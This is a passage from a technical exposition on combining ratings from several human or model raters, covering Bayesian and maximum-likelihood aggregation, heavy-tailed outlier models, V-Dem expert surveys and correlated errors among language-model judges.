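Ghahramani and Kim (2003) named this Bayesian approach in *Bayesian Classifier Combination* and published it under the same title in 2012. They meant it for combining the outputs of several classification programs, but note that the raters may also be people. They use Gibbs sampling, which draws a set of correct answers at random using the current confusion matrices. It then draws new matrices from Dirichlet distributions whose parameters are the prior plus the error counts implied by those answers. After thousands of repetitions, the share of draws in which a reply was good estimates its probability of being good. A rater's error rate varies from draw to draw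 and is never exactly zero, so no rater can permanently overrule the others.

The R package rater also draws samples, but only of $\pi$ and $\theta$. It uses Stan's sampler, which needs derivatives and so can't sample the correct answers, because they are discrete categories. The package therefore sums over the possible answers, as in the Dawid–Skene likelihood. For each draw, it computes the probability of every possible answer by Bayes's theorem, and then it averages these probabilities over the draws.

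On the anaesthetists' data, Pullin and colleagues found almost no uncertainty about 40 of the 45 patients. For one of the other five, the probability was 60% for category 2 and 40% for category 1. When they used the package to find the most probable matrices instead of sampling, the broad conclusions were the same but the estimates moved closer to 0 and 1. They call such estimates overconfident and recommend sampling.

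The package's default prior can cause problems for anyone who doesn't follow this advice. The prior acts like 3.2 earlier errors per row, divided equally among the wrong categories. With five or more categories, each wrong category gets less than one error, and a Dirichlet prior with a parameter below one is highest where that error rate is zero. A search for the most probable value can then end at zero, so the package prints a warning, but sampling is unaffected.

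The prior can also affect estimates more than users expect. On the anaesthetists' data, the package estimates that 7.5% of patients belong in category 4, although it assigns only one patient in 45 there. The default prior adds three imaginary patients to each category, so three of the four patients behind that estimate are imaginary. Pullin and colleagues expect this part of the prior to have little effect on which category each patient is assigned. But anyone who wants to know how common a rare category is should change this default.

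Local optima are still a problem with sampling, because a sampler can spend a long time around one before it finds another. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree, as they did for the anaesthetists. Even chains that agree might all have missed the same optimum.

#### Variational inference

*Variational Bayes* is faster. It searches for the distribution that best approximates the posterior among those in which the answers and the confusion matrices are independent. The algorithm closely resembles EM, but it keeps a Dirichlet distribution for each row of a confusion matrix instead of a single estimate. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) applied the technique to Bayesian classifier combination, aiming to use whatever is known about the raters when data are sparse.

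Variational Bayes gives the rater who was right three times out of three a weight of 2.08, which is finite but larger than the exact weight of 1.61. It is larger because variational Bayes averages the logarithms of the rates instead of the rates themselves.

Variational Bayes, like EM, is sensitive to its starting estimates. Traganitis and Giannakis (2020), in *Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints*, note that it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. They prove bounds on its errors, but only when the starting estimates are already close to the truth.

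Agreement rates can supply such a start. *Spectral methods* estimate the confusion matrices from how often pairs and triples of raters give each combination of ratings, as the formula for $d_A$ did with pairs. A two-stage algorithm by Jordan and his co-authors starts with spectral estimates and refines them with EM. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that the errors of a modified version of EM shrink as fast as any method's can.

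These guarantees help only when there are enough ratings. On the small table, A and B agree four times out of five, A and C three times, and B and C twice. The formula then gives $d_A^2=-0.6$, which is impossible for any reliability.

A prior on reliability also doesn't correct for errors that raters share. Both versions of the model treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so if two raters copied from each other, both would appear highly reliable.

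### Majority voting as a choice of prior

The choice of prior connects several seemingly unrelated methods. Liu and colleagues studied *belief propagation*, an approximate algorithm that passes numbers between items and raters. The number sent from an item to a rater is the log-odds of the item's answer, based on the other raters' votes. The number sent from a rater to an item is a weight, found by averaging over the rater's reliability given the other items. Leaving out the recipient's own contribution prevents a vote from counting as evidence for itself.

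They prove how this algorithm behaves under two extreme priors. Under one, every rater has the same known reliability, above one half, and the algorithm stops after one round and returns the majority vote, as the log-odds rule would. Majority voting is therefore also a Bayesian method, with a prior so firm that no amount of disagreement can change any rater's weight.

The *Haldane prior* is the other extreme, under which each rater is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. With this prior, belief propagation becomes an algorithm that Karger, Oh and Shah proposed in 2011 without deriving it from a probability model. A rater's weight on one item is a sum over the remaining items, which increases when the rater agrees with the weighted votes of others and decreases when the rater disagrees.

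Taken literally, the Haldane prior is absurd because it implies that every rater is always right or always wrong. Any two raters would then agree on everything or on nothing, but A and B in the small table agree on four replies and disagree on one. The prior is also symmetric, so the exact posterior can't favour either answer. Liu and colleagues explain that the algorithm gives useful verdicts only because it starts near the majority vote and usually moves away from the tie.

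EM fits into the same scheme. It differs from a simplified form of variational Bayes only in using the most probable value of each rater's Beta distribution instead of the mean. Running EM with Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) is therefore the same as running the simplified Bayesian method with Beta(*a*, *b*). Adding 1 to each parameter in EM removes the lock-in.

Liu and colleagues recommend a prior between the extremes, and Beta(2, 1) worked well in their simulations of 1,000 items. In one set of simulations, half of the raters had a reliability of 0.9 and the other half guessed. Belief propagation with Beta(2, 1) made hardly more errors there than with the true prior, even though Beta(2, 1) makes intermediate reliabilities common. Symmetric priors did worse when each item had few raters. EM with Beta(2, 1) became less accurate as the share of raters who were usually wrong increased, and Liu and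 colleagues suspect that its estimates were getting stuck at 0 or 1.

Sometimes people set the prior according to the amount of data instead of what they know about the raters. *Multi-Label Annotation Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Wei, Zeng and Yin, 2017) uses Beta(12, 1) if items have fewer than two ratings on average, Beta(6, 1) if they have fewer than four, and Beta(4, 1) otherwise. This makes no sense as a belief about the raters, because they don't become more accurate when a project has fewer of them. It can be defended as a way to keep the algorithm close to majority voting until there is enough evidence to depart from it. But Beta(12, 1) has a mean reliability of 92%, and it is used when there is the least data to correct that estimate.

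### Comparisons on human labels

The published comparisons described here all predate 2025 and used human raters. Simpson and Gurevych ran the most direct test of maximum likelihood against averaging, applying both versions of the Dawid–Skene model to three sets of crowdsourced labels. In the first, 47 people marked names in news text, with about five people per document. In the second, 312 people marked descriptions of trial participants in medical abstracts, with six people per abstract. In the third, 105 people marked arguments for or against a position, with five people per sentence.

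The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well the final labels match the experts' labels. Cross-entropy error measures the quality of the probabilities, and it rises steeply when a method gives a wrong label a high probability.

| Method | Names: F1 | Names: error | Trials: F1 | Trials: error | Arguments: F1 | Arguments: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 65.4 | 6.24 | 64.3 | 2.55 | 34.8 | 14.03 |
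| Dawid–Skene, maximum likelihood | 74.4 | 2.80 | 68.7 | 0.44 | 47.4 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian classifier combination | 74.4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 0.27 | 46.4 | 0.85 |

Estimating the raters' confusion matrices improved on majority voting by 4 to 13 points. Putting a prior on those matrices made almost no further difference to the labels. For the names, precision and recall were identical with and without the prior. Maximum likelihood had a one-point advantage on the arguments, but this means little because there were only 100 test items. The prior did improve the probabilities, cutting the error by more than four fifths for the names, over a third for the trials and an eighth for the arguments.

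The simpler habit model did worse than either version on all three tasks, with F1 scores of 70.0, 39.0 and 32.0. So the advice to use few parameters when there are many categories did not help here, even though marking names in this scheme involves nine possible labels and 72 free parameters per rater.

Combining raters can also be worse than picking one. On the arguments, the best single rater scored 60.0, well above all the methods in the table, although finding that rater requires expert labels. Simpson and Gurevych's own model, which also takes into account that a rater's label for one word depends on the label for the word before, scored 60.1.

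Liu and colleagues' tests on human labels show when a full confusion matrix helps. In one, 39 people judged whether each of 108 photographs showed an Indigo Bunting or a Blue Grosbeak, two similar blue birds. All the methods that gave each rater a single reliability did poorly, whether they maximised or averaged. Versions with two rates per rater did much better, probably because many of the raters said yes too readily. On two language tasks, with 800 and 462 items, one rate and two rates did equally well, and Karger, Oh and Shah's algorithm did surprisingly badly.

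Raters can be more accurate on one category than another, as a set of dental ratings from the rater package shows. Five dentists judged from X-rays whether teeth had decayed. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy, and only the fifth dentist called another 789 decayed. According to the fitted model, the fifth dentist is better than the others at finding decay but worse at recognising healthy teeth, a difference that a single reliability per dentist could not have expressed.

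Other evidence favours Bayesian versions more generally. Simpson and Gurevych cite a 2013 result by Simpson and colleagues that Bayesian classifier combination can beat maximum likelihood and simple heuristics on labels from image annotators. They also cite 2018 tests by Paun and colleagues on language tasks with varying amounts of data and noise. Kim and Ghahramani report that their Bayesian methods did well against majority voting on several data sets. Most of these results come from researchers proposing a Bayesian method, so some caution is warranted.

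*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found less benefit from modelling raters. On many real data sets, majority voting did better than most of the models tested, and the best earlier model beat it only by a small margin. The paper attributes this partly to a mismatch between earlier experiments and practice, where projects usually collect at least five labels per item. The raters on many projects may also be about equally good, so that errors in estimating their weights reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Simpson and Gurevych's three tasks also had about five labels per item, but majority voting lost on all of them. Their raters seem to have varied more. On the arguments, the worst scored 21.9 and the best 60.0.

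### When the two approaches give the same answer

The Bayesian method gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood if every prior is uniform and the Bayesian reports only the most probable rates. A uniform prior adds nothing to the counts, so the Bayesian method then has all the problems of maximum likelihood, including the lock-in.

Estimates made with and without a prior nearly coincide when every row of each rater's confusion matrix has plenty of data. The number of ratings per row is worth checking, because a rater with 500 ratings has seen only about five items from a category that makes up 1% of the items. The prior will still matter for that category when it no longer matters for the others.

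The methods often agree on verdicts long before they agree on probabilities, as with the marked names and the five replies. If a developer only needs a label for each item, and each rater has judged many items, EM with slightly smoothed counts is usually enough. The difference in probabilities matters if the developer uses them to choose which items to send to an expert for review. After EM has converged on the small table, its probabilities suggest that none of the five replies needs review, while the exact posterior gives reply 3 a 37% chance of being bad.

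## Numerical scores and outlying raters

Many graders give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose the developer asks for a score from 1 to 10. The usual starting model treats the score that rater *j* gives to reply *i* as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij}=\theta_i+b_j+e_{ij},\qquad e_{ij}\sim N(0,\sigma_j^2)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the reply's true quality, $b_j$ is the rater's leniency and $e_{ij}$ is noise, whose variance $\sigma_j^2$ differs between raters. A rater's *precision*, $\tau_j=1/\sigma_j^2$, corresponds to reliability in the case of votes.

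If we know every leniency and precision, the log-likelihood of $\theta_i$ is $-\tfrac12\sum_j\tau_j(y_{ij}-b_j-\theta_i)^2$ plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{\sum_j\tau_j\,(y_{ij}-b_j)}{\sum_j\tau_j}$$

This is an average of the scores, corrected for leniency and weighted by precision. A rater whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 gets a quarter of the weight of one whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging is right here because each score estimates the quantity we want, although it was a mistake for votes and probabilities. A normal prior on the reply's quality is included in the average as one more score.

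The standard error of this estimate is $1/\sqrt{\sum_j\tau_j}$, which doesn't depend on the scores. Four raters with a standard deviation of 1 give a standard error of 0.5 whether they score a reply 6, 6, 6, 6 or 7, 7, 8, 1. As in Condorcet's formula, disagreement can't lower our confidence if we assume we know how good the raters are.

### Leniency and scale use

We can compare two raters' leniency only if they scored some of the same replies or a chain of other raters links them. Otherwise, the one with lower scores may be harsher or may just have scored worse replies. Even with full overlap, adding a point to every leniency and subtracting a point from every quality leaves the fit unchanged, so we also need a convention, such as setting the average leniency to zero.

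A single leniency value per rater may be too simple. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe two reviewers for whom a 0.2 from the first means the same as a 0.1 from the second, but a 0.3 from the first means the same as a 0.9 from the second, so no constant shift can reconcile their scores. Corrections estimated from a few scores also add noise. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising the reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

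Some people respond by keeping only each rater's ranking. Wang and Shah prove that this discards useful information, even if all we know about a reviewer's scale is that better papers get higher scores. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Rankings are useless here because each reviewer sees only one paper. Always choosing the paper with the higher score may be no better than tossing a coin, because one reviewer may score any paper higher than the other would. But choosing it with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores is always more likely than a coin toss to pick the better paper.

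In their example, the papers are worth 4 and 7. One reviewer would score them 1 and 5, and the other 6 and 8. Each reviewer scores only one paper, so we see either 1 and 8, which is the right order, or 6 and 5, which is the wrong order but a much smaller gap. With one of the probability functions they suggest, this rule picks the better paper 59% of the time. With less favourable scales, the gain can be tiny.

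### How maximum likelihood can trust one rater completely

Usually we know neither the qualities nor the precisions. *Joint maximum likelihood* chooses all of them, and the leniencies, to fit the scores best. Leaving out a constant, rater *j* contributes this factor to the likelihood over *n* replies:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^{\,n}}\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(y_{ij}-b_j-\theta_i)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

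If we set rater 1's leniency to zero and every reply's quality to rater 1's score, the exponent is zero and rater 1's factor is $1/\sigma_1^n$. As $\sigma_1$ shrinks towards zero, this factor grows without limit, while the other raters' factors stay the same. With ten replies, each tenfold cut in $\sigma_1$ multiplies the likelihood by ten billion. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and the same argument works for any rater. EM's estimate of an infallible rater from fifteen votes was a similar error, but the likelihood in that case stayed finite.

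Averaging over the item qualities removes most of the problem. Suppose they come from a normal distribution with variance $\omega^2$. Under this model, a perfectly precise rater's scores are draws from that distribution, so their density is finite.

But if two raters agree on every reply apart from a constant difference, the likelihood still becomes infinite as both their variances go to zero. This can easily happen with whole-number scores and few replies. A rater's best-fitting variance can also be zero when the likelihood is finite. For example, if A always scores midway between B and C, the maximum likelihood estimate of A's variance is zero, because the errors of B and C around A's scores always cancel.

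A prior on the precision prevents both. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to $\tau^{\nu/2-1}e^{-\nu s^2\tau/2}$, which acts like ν earlier scores with a typical error of *s*. The likelihood grows at most as a power of τ, and the exponential term shrinks faster than any power grows. Some priors that look neutral don't have this effect. With a flat prior on ln σ, for example, the posterior has infinite mass near σ = 0, even after averaging over the qualities.

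### How a lone outlier loses influence

A gamma prior also changes how the model handles a single conflict. If a score is a distance *r* from the true quality, averaging its density over the unknown precision gives

$$\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\tau}\,e^{-\tau r^2/2}\;\tau^{\nu/2-1}e^{-\nu s^2\tau/2}\,d\tau\;\propto\;\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

This is Student's *t* distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Its tails are *heavy*, meaning that large errors are much less improbable than under a normal distribution. Given *r*, the rater's expected precision is

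$$\frac{\nu+1}{\nu s^2+r^2}$$

The most probable quality is the average of the scores weighted by these precisions. A score's pull on the average is its weight times its distance from the average. This pull increases until the distance reaches $s\sqrt\nu$, then falls towards zero.

With a separate prior on each rater, the weight of a vote on a single item depends on the rater's mean reliability, regardless of how the others voted. A numerical score differs because its distance from the other scores is evidence about the rater's precision.

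Take scores of 7, 7, 8 and 1 from four equally lenient raters. If their noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 5.75, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 6.7 that contains none of the four scores. With the gamma prior, ν = 3 and *s* = 1, the most probable quality is 7.12 and the standard error rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows what happens as the fourth score moves away from the other three:

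| Fourth score | Estimate, normal errors | Estimate, Student-*t* errors | Expected precision of the fourth rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.25 | 7.22 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 6.75 | 6.95 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 7.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 5.75 | 7.12 | 0.10 |
| No fourth score | 7.33 | 7.31 | – |

With Student-*t* errors, a fourth score of 5 lowers the estimate more than a fourth score of 1 does.

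This protection weakens as raters score more items. Each score reduces the uncertainty about a rater's precision, which brings the *t* distribution closer to a normal one. If all four raters have scored fifty earlier items with a typical error of 1, the scores 7, 7, 8 and 1 give an estimate of 6.14. The model keeps the protection only if it allows precision to vary from score to score, so that a good rater can occasionally make a large error.

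### Which scores a heavy-tailed model rejects

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on conflicts between sources of information. Models built on normal distributions typically produce a compromise that may contradict every source. Heavy-tailed models usually favour one source and wholly or partly reject the other as the conflict becomes more extreme.

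When two groups of scores conflict, the tails of the error distributions determine which group the model rejects. Suppose the groups are a large distance *D* apart. If the true quality is near one group's scores, each rater in the other group has made an error of about *D*, which has a density of roughly $D^{-(\nu+1)}$. The model therefore rejects the group with the smaller total of ν + 1, which is the group with fewer raters when all raters have the same ν.

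Raters whose errors have lighter tails are therefore harder to reject, and if the scores are far enough apart, one rater with normal errors can outweigh any number of raters with Student-*t* errors. If we are sure that the rater who gave the 1 has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, but keep the gamma prior for the other three, the estimate drops to 3.7, below the plain average of 5.75.

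A normal prior on quality can cause the same trouble, because a model with heavy-tailed ratings may then treat the scores of a truly exceptional reply as errors. Gagnon (2021), who studies the problem in regression, describes heavy-tailed priors as the typical remedy when the prior conflicts with the data. But someone still has to choose the size of the tails. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, note that this choice is crucial in a conflict, while prior information about it is very weak. O’Hagan and Pericchi add that the theorems don't yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

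If the groups are the same size, the posterior favors neither. For scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9, the normal model gives 5, with a 95% interval from 4 to 6. With Student-*t* errors, the posterior has peaks at 1.4 and 8.6, and the probability that the quality is between 4 and 6 is only 4%. The posterior mean is still 5, so reporting only the mean gives a score that is unlikely under the model. Two groups of equal size produce two peaks whenever each is more than $s\sqrt\nu$ (here 1.73) from the midpoint.

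One more 9 gives the upper camp a probability of 99.4%. This is far higher than any of the earlier results for a 3–2 vote, because this model treats large errors as rare and independent. Such high confidence is unwarranted if the three raters who gave a 9 all missed the same flaw for the same reason.

### V-Dem's country experts

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, uses a model of this kind. More than 4,200 experts rate countries on questions such as freedom from political killings, which is scored from 0 to 4. About five experts rate each country in each year.

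*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert perceives a country's true level with some noise, then picks a category by comparing that perception with their own thresholds. Thresholds are more flexible than a single leniency parameter because two experts may agree on what counts as "systematic" killing but disagree on where "occasional" begins. The model partially pools the thresholds, clustering each expert's around a country average and the country averages around a world average.

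Each expert also has a *discrimination* parameter, β = 1/σ. Its prior is normal with mean 1 and excludes negative values, which assumes that every expert knows which end of the scale is which. Given the experts' perceptions, the estimate for a country is a weighted mean. (Pemstein and colleagues print β as the weight, but for normal errors it should be β², so an expert with β = 2 counts for four experts with β = 1, not two.)

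Most experts know only one country, so countries share few raters. When V-Dem's researchers used a prior centred on zero, the estimates for countries with consistently excellent ratings shrank towards the middle. The estimate for the Netherlands dropped in 2013–2014, the only period in which all of its experts agreed that it was free from political killings. The researchers now centre the prior for each country and year on the average rating, weighted by the experts' own confidence. This uses the ratings twice, but the prior is wide enough for the estimates to differ from the average where the data allow it.

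The project also asks experts to rate *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary countries, so that experts from different countries rate some of the same cases. If no expert changes a rating for several years, the model counts those years as one observation, because counting each year separately would make the experts look very reliable.

Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, compared six versions of this approach with simple averages, using 1,048 experts' ratings of political killings. The estimates from all six correlated highly with the averages but differed more in their uncertainty. For Russia and Turkey, the 95% intervals around the averages covered the whole scale in many years, while the models' intervals were tighter. Tighter intervals are an improvement only if they are accurate, which is hard to check because nobody knows the true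 values.

Marquardt and Pemstein therefore simulated ratings from known values under 21 sets of assumptions. The version with separate thresholds and reliabilities generally did about as well as the average when the experts' reliability varied little or moderately, and better when it varied a lot. When experts differed by large constant shifts, a version with a single leniency per expert did better. In Marquardt and Pemstein's later simulations, in *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys* (2021), the models also beat the average when experts varied a lot and performed similarly when they varied little. In the 2017 simulations, however, the experts made only kinds of error that at least one of the models could represent, so models may do worse with real experts.

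### When the outlier is right

V-Dem's data include two striking outliers. One expert on Russia rated the country as *most* free from political killings during the Stalinist period. One expert on Canada reported occasional political killings until the 1960s, while all the other experts on Canada rated it as free from them since 1900.

The models with separate reliabilities gave the expert on Russia much less influence, which seems right. The Canadian case is harder to judge. Pemstein and colleagues note that many states actively hide such killings, so a lone expert may know of cases that the others missed. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that agreement among experts doesn't establish validity. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that V-Dem's experts don't record the factual basis for their ratings, so a dissenting rating is hard to check. Maerz proposes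 using language models to supply background information, with references, for the experts to verify.

Three raters might score a reply 7, 7 and 8 while a fourth gives it a 1. A Student-*t* model discounts the 1 equally whether the fourth rater was careless or was the only one to notice that the reply cited a court case that doesn't exist.

To judge whether a lone very low score reflects a hidden flaw, it would help to know how often raters notice such flaws and how often they give very low scores to sound replies. Suppose that 5% of replies have a hidden flaw, and that each rater independently has a 25% chance of noticing it and giving a score of 1. If each rater also has a 1% chance of giving a sound reply a score of 1, a reply with a single 1 among four scores has a 36% probability of being flawed. If that chance is 10%, the probability is only 7%.

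To measure these rates, a developer could have specialists check the replies that received one very low score, along with a random sample of the rest. Asking raters to explain any very low score would also help. The other raters could then recheck the reply, which would settle the question if they found that the citation was fake.

More raters would help too, but only with a model that allows for hidden flaws. With the lower false-alarm rate, about 25 out of 100 raters would give a flawed reply a 1, while only about one would give a sound reply a 1. That difference clearly distinguishes the two replies, but a Student-*t* model would still give an estimate close to the other 75 raters' scores.

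## Raters who share errors

A hundred raters can expose a hidden flaw only if each has a separate chance of noticing it. If none of them can look up court cases, they will all miss a fake citation. Their ratings are then not conditionally independent, and a hundred high scores provide little more evidence than one.

Raters who saw the same misleading evidence, copied one another or learned from the same training text agree more often than their accuracy would explain. A method that estimates reliability from agreement therefore tends to favour the largest group of similar raters.

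### Three near-copies and two independent raters

Suppose that three raters are language models fine-tuned from the same base model, which judges 70% of replies correctly. Each repeats the base model's verdict 95% of the time and otherwise reverses it, so each is right 68% of the time. Two other raters, B and C, are unrelated to the base model and to each other, and each is right 80% of the time. Half of the replies are good.

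Two near-copies agree on 90.5% of replies, B and C agree on 68%, and a near-copy agrees with B or C on 60.8%. Subtracting the disagreements gives $c_{ij}$ values of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.216. The formula for estimating reliability from three raters' agreement rates then gives a near-copy

$$d^2=\frac{0.81\times0.81}{0.81}=0.81$$

when we apply it to the three near-copies, which means a reliability of 95%. When we apply it to B and two near-copies, $d^2$ is 0.216²/0.81, or 0.0576, and B's reliability comes out at 62%. These figures are how often each rater agrees with the base model. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to all five raters would end up close to them, because the agreement among the near-copies is the strongest pattern in the data.

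Now the near-copies all pass a reply, and B and C both fail it. With the estimated reliabilities, the reply has a 99.96% probability of being good. The correct probability is 13%. Over many replies, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|
| Weights learned from agreement | 70% |
| Majority vote | 72% |
| B alone | 80% |
| Log-odds weights from a long record on gold items | 86% |
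| Exact rule, allowing for the near-copies | 86% |

On the gold items, the near-copies are right only 68% of the time, which gives them a combined weight of 2.26, less than the 2.77 of B and C. But the probabilities are still wrong. If the near-copies pass a reply while B and C split, the log-odds rule gives 91%, and the correct figure is 70%. A fourth near-copy would also let them outvote B and C. So besides counting each rater's errors on the gold items, we need to count how often raters are wrong together.

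### When agreement is a warning

Sometimes everyone agrees because something has broken. Let each rater be 90% reliable with independent errors, except that a common fault affects 1% of replies, good and bad alike, and makes every rater say yes. (A grading script that records a blank response as a pass would do this.) The likelihood ratio of a unanimous yes from *n* raters is

$$\frac{0.01+0.99\times0.9^n}{0.01+0.99\times0.1^n}$$

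| Raters, all saying yes | Ratio without the fault | Ratio with a 1% fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 40.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 35.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 13.0 |

By the third vote, the fault is the main way a bad reply could get a unanimous yes. Further votes can't make the fault less likely, but they do make a good reply less likely to avoid a mistaken no, so the ratio falls towards one.

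A single dissent rules this fault out, so a 9–1 vote has a ratio of 9⁸, or about 43 million, compared with 35.5 for 10–0. With four or more raters, one dissent makes the majority's verdict more credible than unanimity would. Even the 56–44 vote again has a higher ratio than 10–0. Under a prior on shared reliability, by contrast, conflict always weakened the majority.

The ratio of 43 million for 9–1 is not credible, because it assumes that every rater says yes when the fault occurs. If each rater still has a 1% chance of saying no when it occurs, the ratio drops to 421, which is still about ten times the ratio for 10–0.

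Both effects can operate at once. If the 1% fault remains but a Beta(2, 1) prior on shared reliability replaces the known 90%, the likelihood ratio for the majority answer is 7 after a 10–0 vote and 5 after a 9–1 vote, so the unanimous vote is stronger evidence. With twenty raters, the ratio is 7 for 20–0 and 10 for 19–1. A vote with one dissenter becomes the stronger evidence once there are fifteen raters.

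In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) apply this kind of model to police identity parades. Using earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of parades are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that a witness at a biased parade picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. With even prior odds, the probability of guilt is 79% after one identification and peaks at 94% after three. It falls to 59% after ten unanimous identifications and 52% after thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

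Gunn and colleagues assume the 1% rate and suspect that the true rate is higher. They also assume that a biased identity parade affects every witness and provides no information about guilt. If a biased parade still provides some information, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as votes accumulate.

They use the same model to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges voted to condemn. With their figures and a 1% chance of biased proceedings, the probability of guilt is 59% for a 23–0 vote, 79% for 22–1 and 99% for 20–3. But it is more than 99.9% for a 13–10 vote, which is hard to accept. The model allows for biased proceedings but otherwise treats the judges' error rates as known, so it has the same problem with close votes as Condorcet's formula.

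Gunn and colleagues' example from cryptography needs fewer assumptions. A common test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 independent rounds should reduce the risk to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a computer that has been running for a month, and extra rounds can't reduce the risk below that.

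The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2004). According to Atkinson and Romeijn, Bovens and Hartmann added a positive correlation between votes to Condorcet's model and found that a small unanimous jury can then be more credible than a larger divided one with the same margin. On this view, the coherence of the votes is itself a sign that they are true, and it can matter more than the margin. Atkinson and Romeijn call the model successful but object that its user has to choose the parameters that determine how much jury size matters.

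Whether agreement should reassure us depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose the shared fault makes every rater toss a coin instead of saying yes, and that it affects 10% of replies. Raters who toss coins seldom all agree, so unanimity is evidence that the raters are working properly. The ratio is about 3,200 for a 10–0 vote and 360 for 9–1, and it keeps growing with the size of a unanimous panel.

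### Raters who see the same evidence

A panel can also err when nothing has malfunctioned. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors don't observe guilt directly. They all rely on the same evidence, which may be misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If the defendant is guilty and ten jurors have wrongly voted to acquit, the evidence probably misled them, so the eleventh is likely to make the same mistake.

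Their model therefore makes the votes independent given the evidence instead of given the truth. Let *p* be the probability that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, and let *e* be the probability that the ideal reading is correct. If both are the same for guilty and innocent defendants, the likelihood ratio of a vote is

$$\frac{e\,k+(1-e)}{(1-e)\,k+e},\qquad k=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\text{margin}}$$

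This ratio cannot exceed *e*/(1 − *e*), however large the margin. With *p* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.9, a 3–2 vote has a ratio of 1.9, a 5–0 vote has a ratio of 8, and the ceiling is 9. At even prior odds, no vote can make guilt more than 90% probable, so a court that requires 95% could never convict, even with a unanimous jury of any size.

As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches *e*, because extra jurors remove mistakes in reading the evidence but don't change the evidence itself. A court needs new evidence to do better. Similarly, one rater who can search court records may help more than a hundred who can't.

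Dietrich and List's result also fits the earlier approach of putting a prior on shared reliability. The formula above follows if the whole panel's reliability is *p* with probability *e* and 1 − *p* otherwise. A prior can therefore represent misleading evidence if it allows panels to be worse than chance, which Laplace's prior does not. A single shared reliability can't represent the common fault, because a panel that always says yes is always right about good replies and always wrong about bad ones. We need separate error rates for good and bad replies, with a prior under which both can change for the whole panel at once.

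### Counting effective raters

If *n* raters' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their errors has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. The *effective number of raters* is the number of independent raters whose average would vary equally:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.4, five raters count as 1.9 and a hundred count as 2.5. No panel can exceed 1/ρ.

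This number describes an equally weighted average and can mislead when we use it for anything else. For the three near-copies plus B and C, the average error correlation is 0.23, so the formula gives 2.6 effective raters. Giving the near-copies less weight would make the same panel's average more accurate. The number is more misleading when raters share the common fault. On bad replies, the fault produces an error correlation of only 0.08, so twenty raters count as 7.8. Yet a yes from all twenty has a ratio of 13, hardly more than the 9 from a single rater without the fault.

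Differences in item difficulty can make raters' errors correlated even if the raters didn't copy or learn from the same source. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on easy items and 40% on hard ones, and half the items are hard. Even if they err independently on each item, their errors have a correlation of 0.17 across all items.

Measured correlations between language models are much higher than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas with independent errors they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. A unanimous verdict was therefore right at least 85% of the time, and more often if the judges chose different wrong labels on some of the 51 items. In 51% of the errors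 on those items, the judge chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helps more than adding another prompt. But at 0.34, an unlimited number of families would be equivalent to only 2.9 independent judges. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

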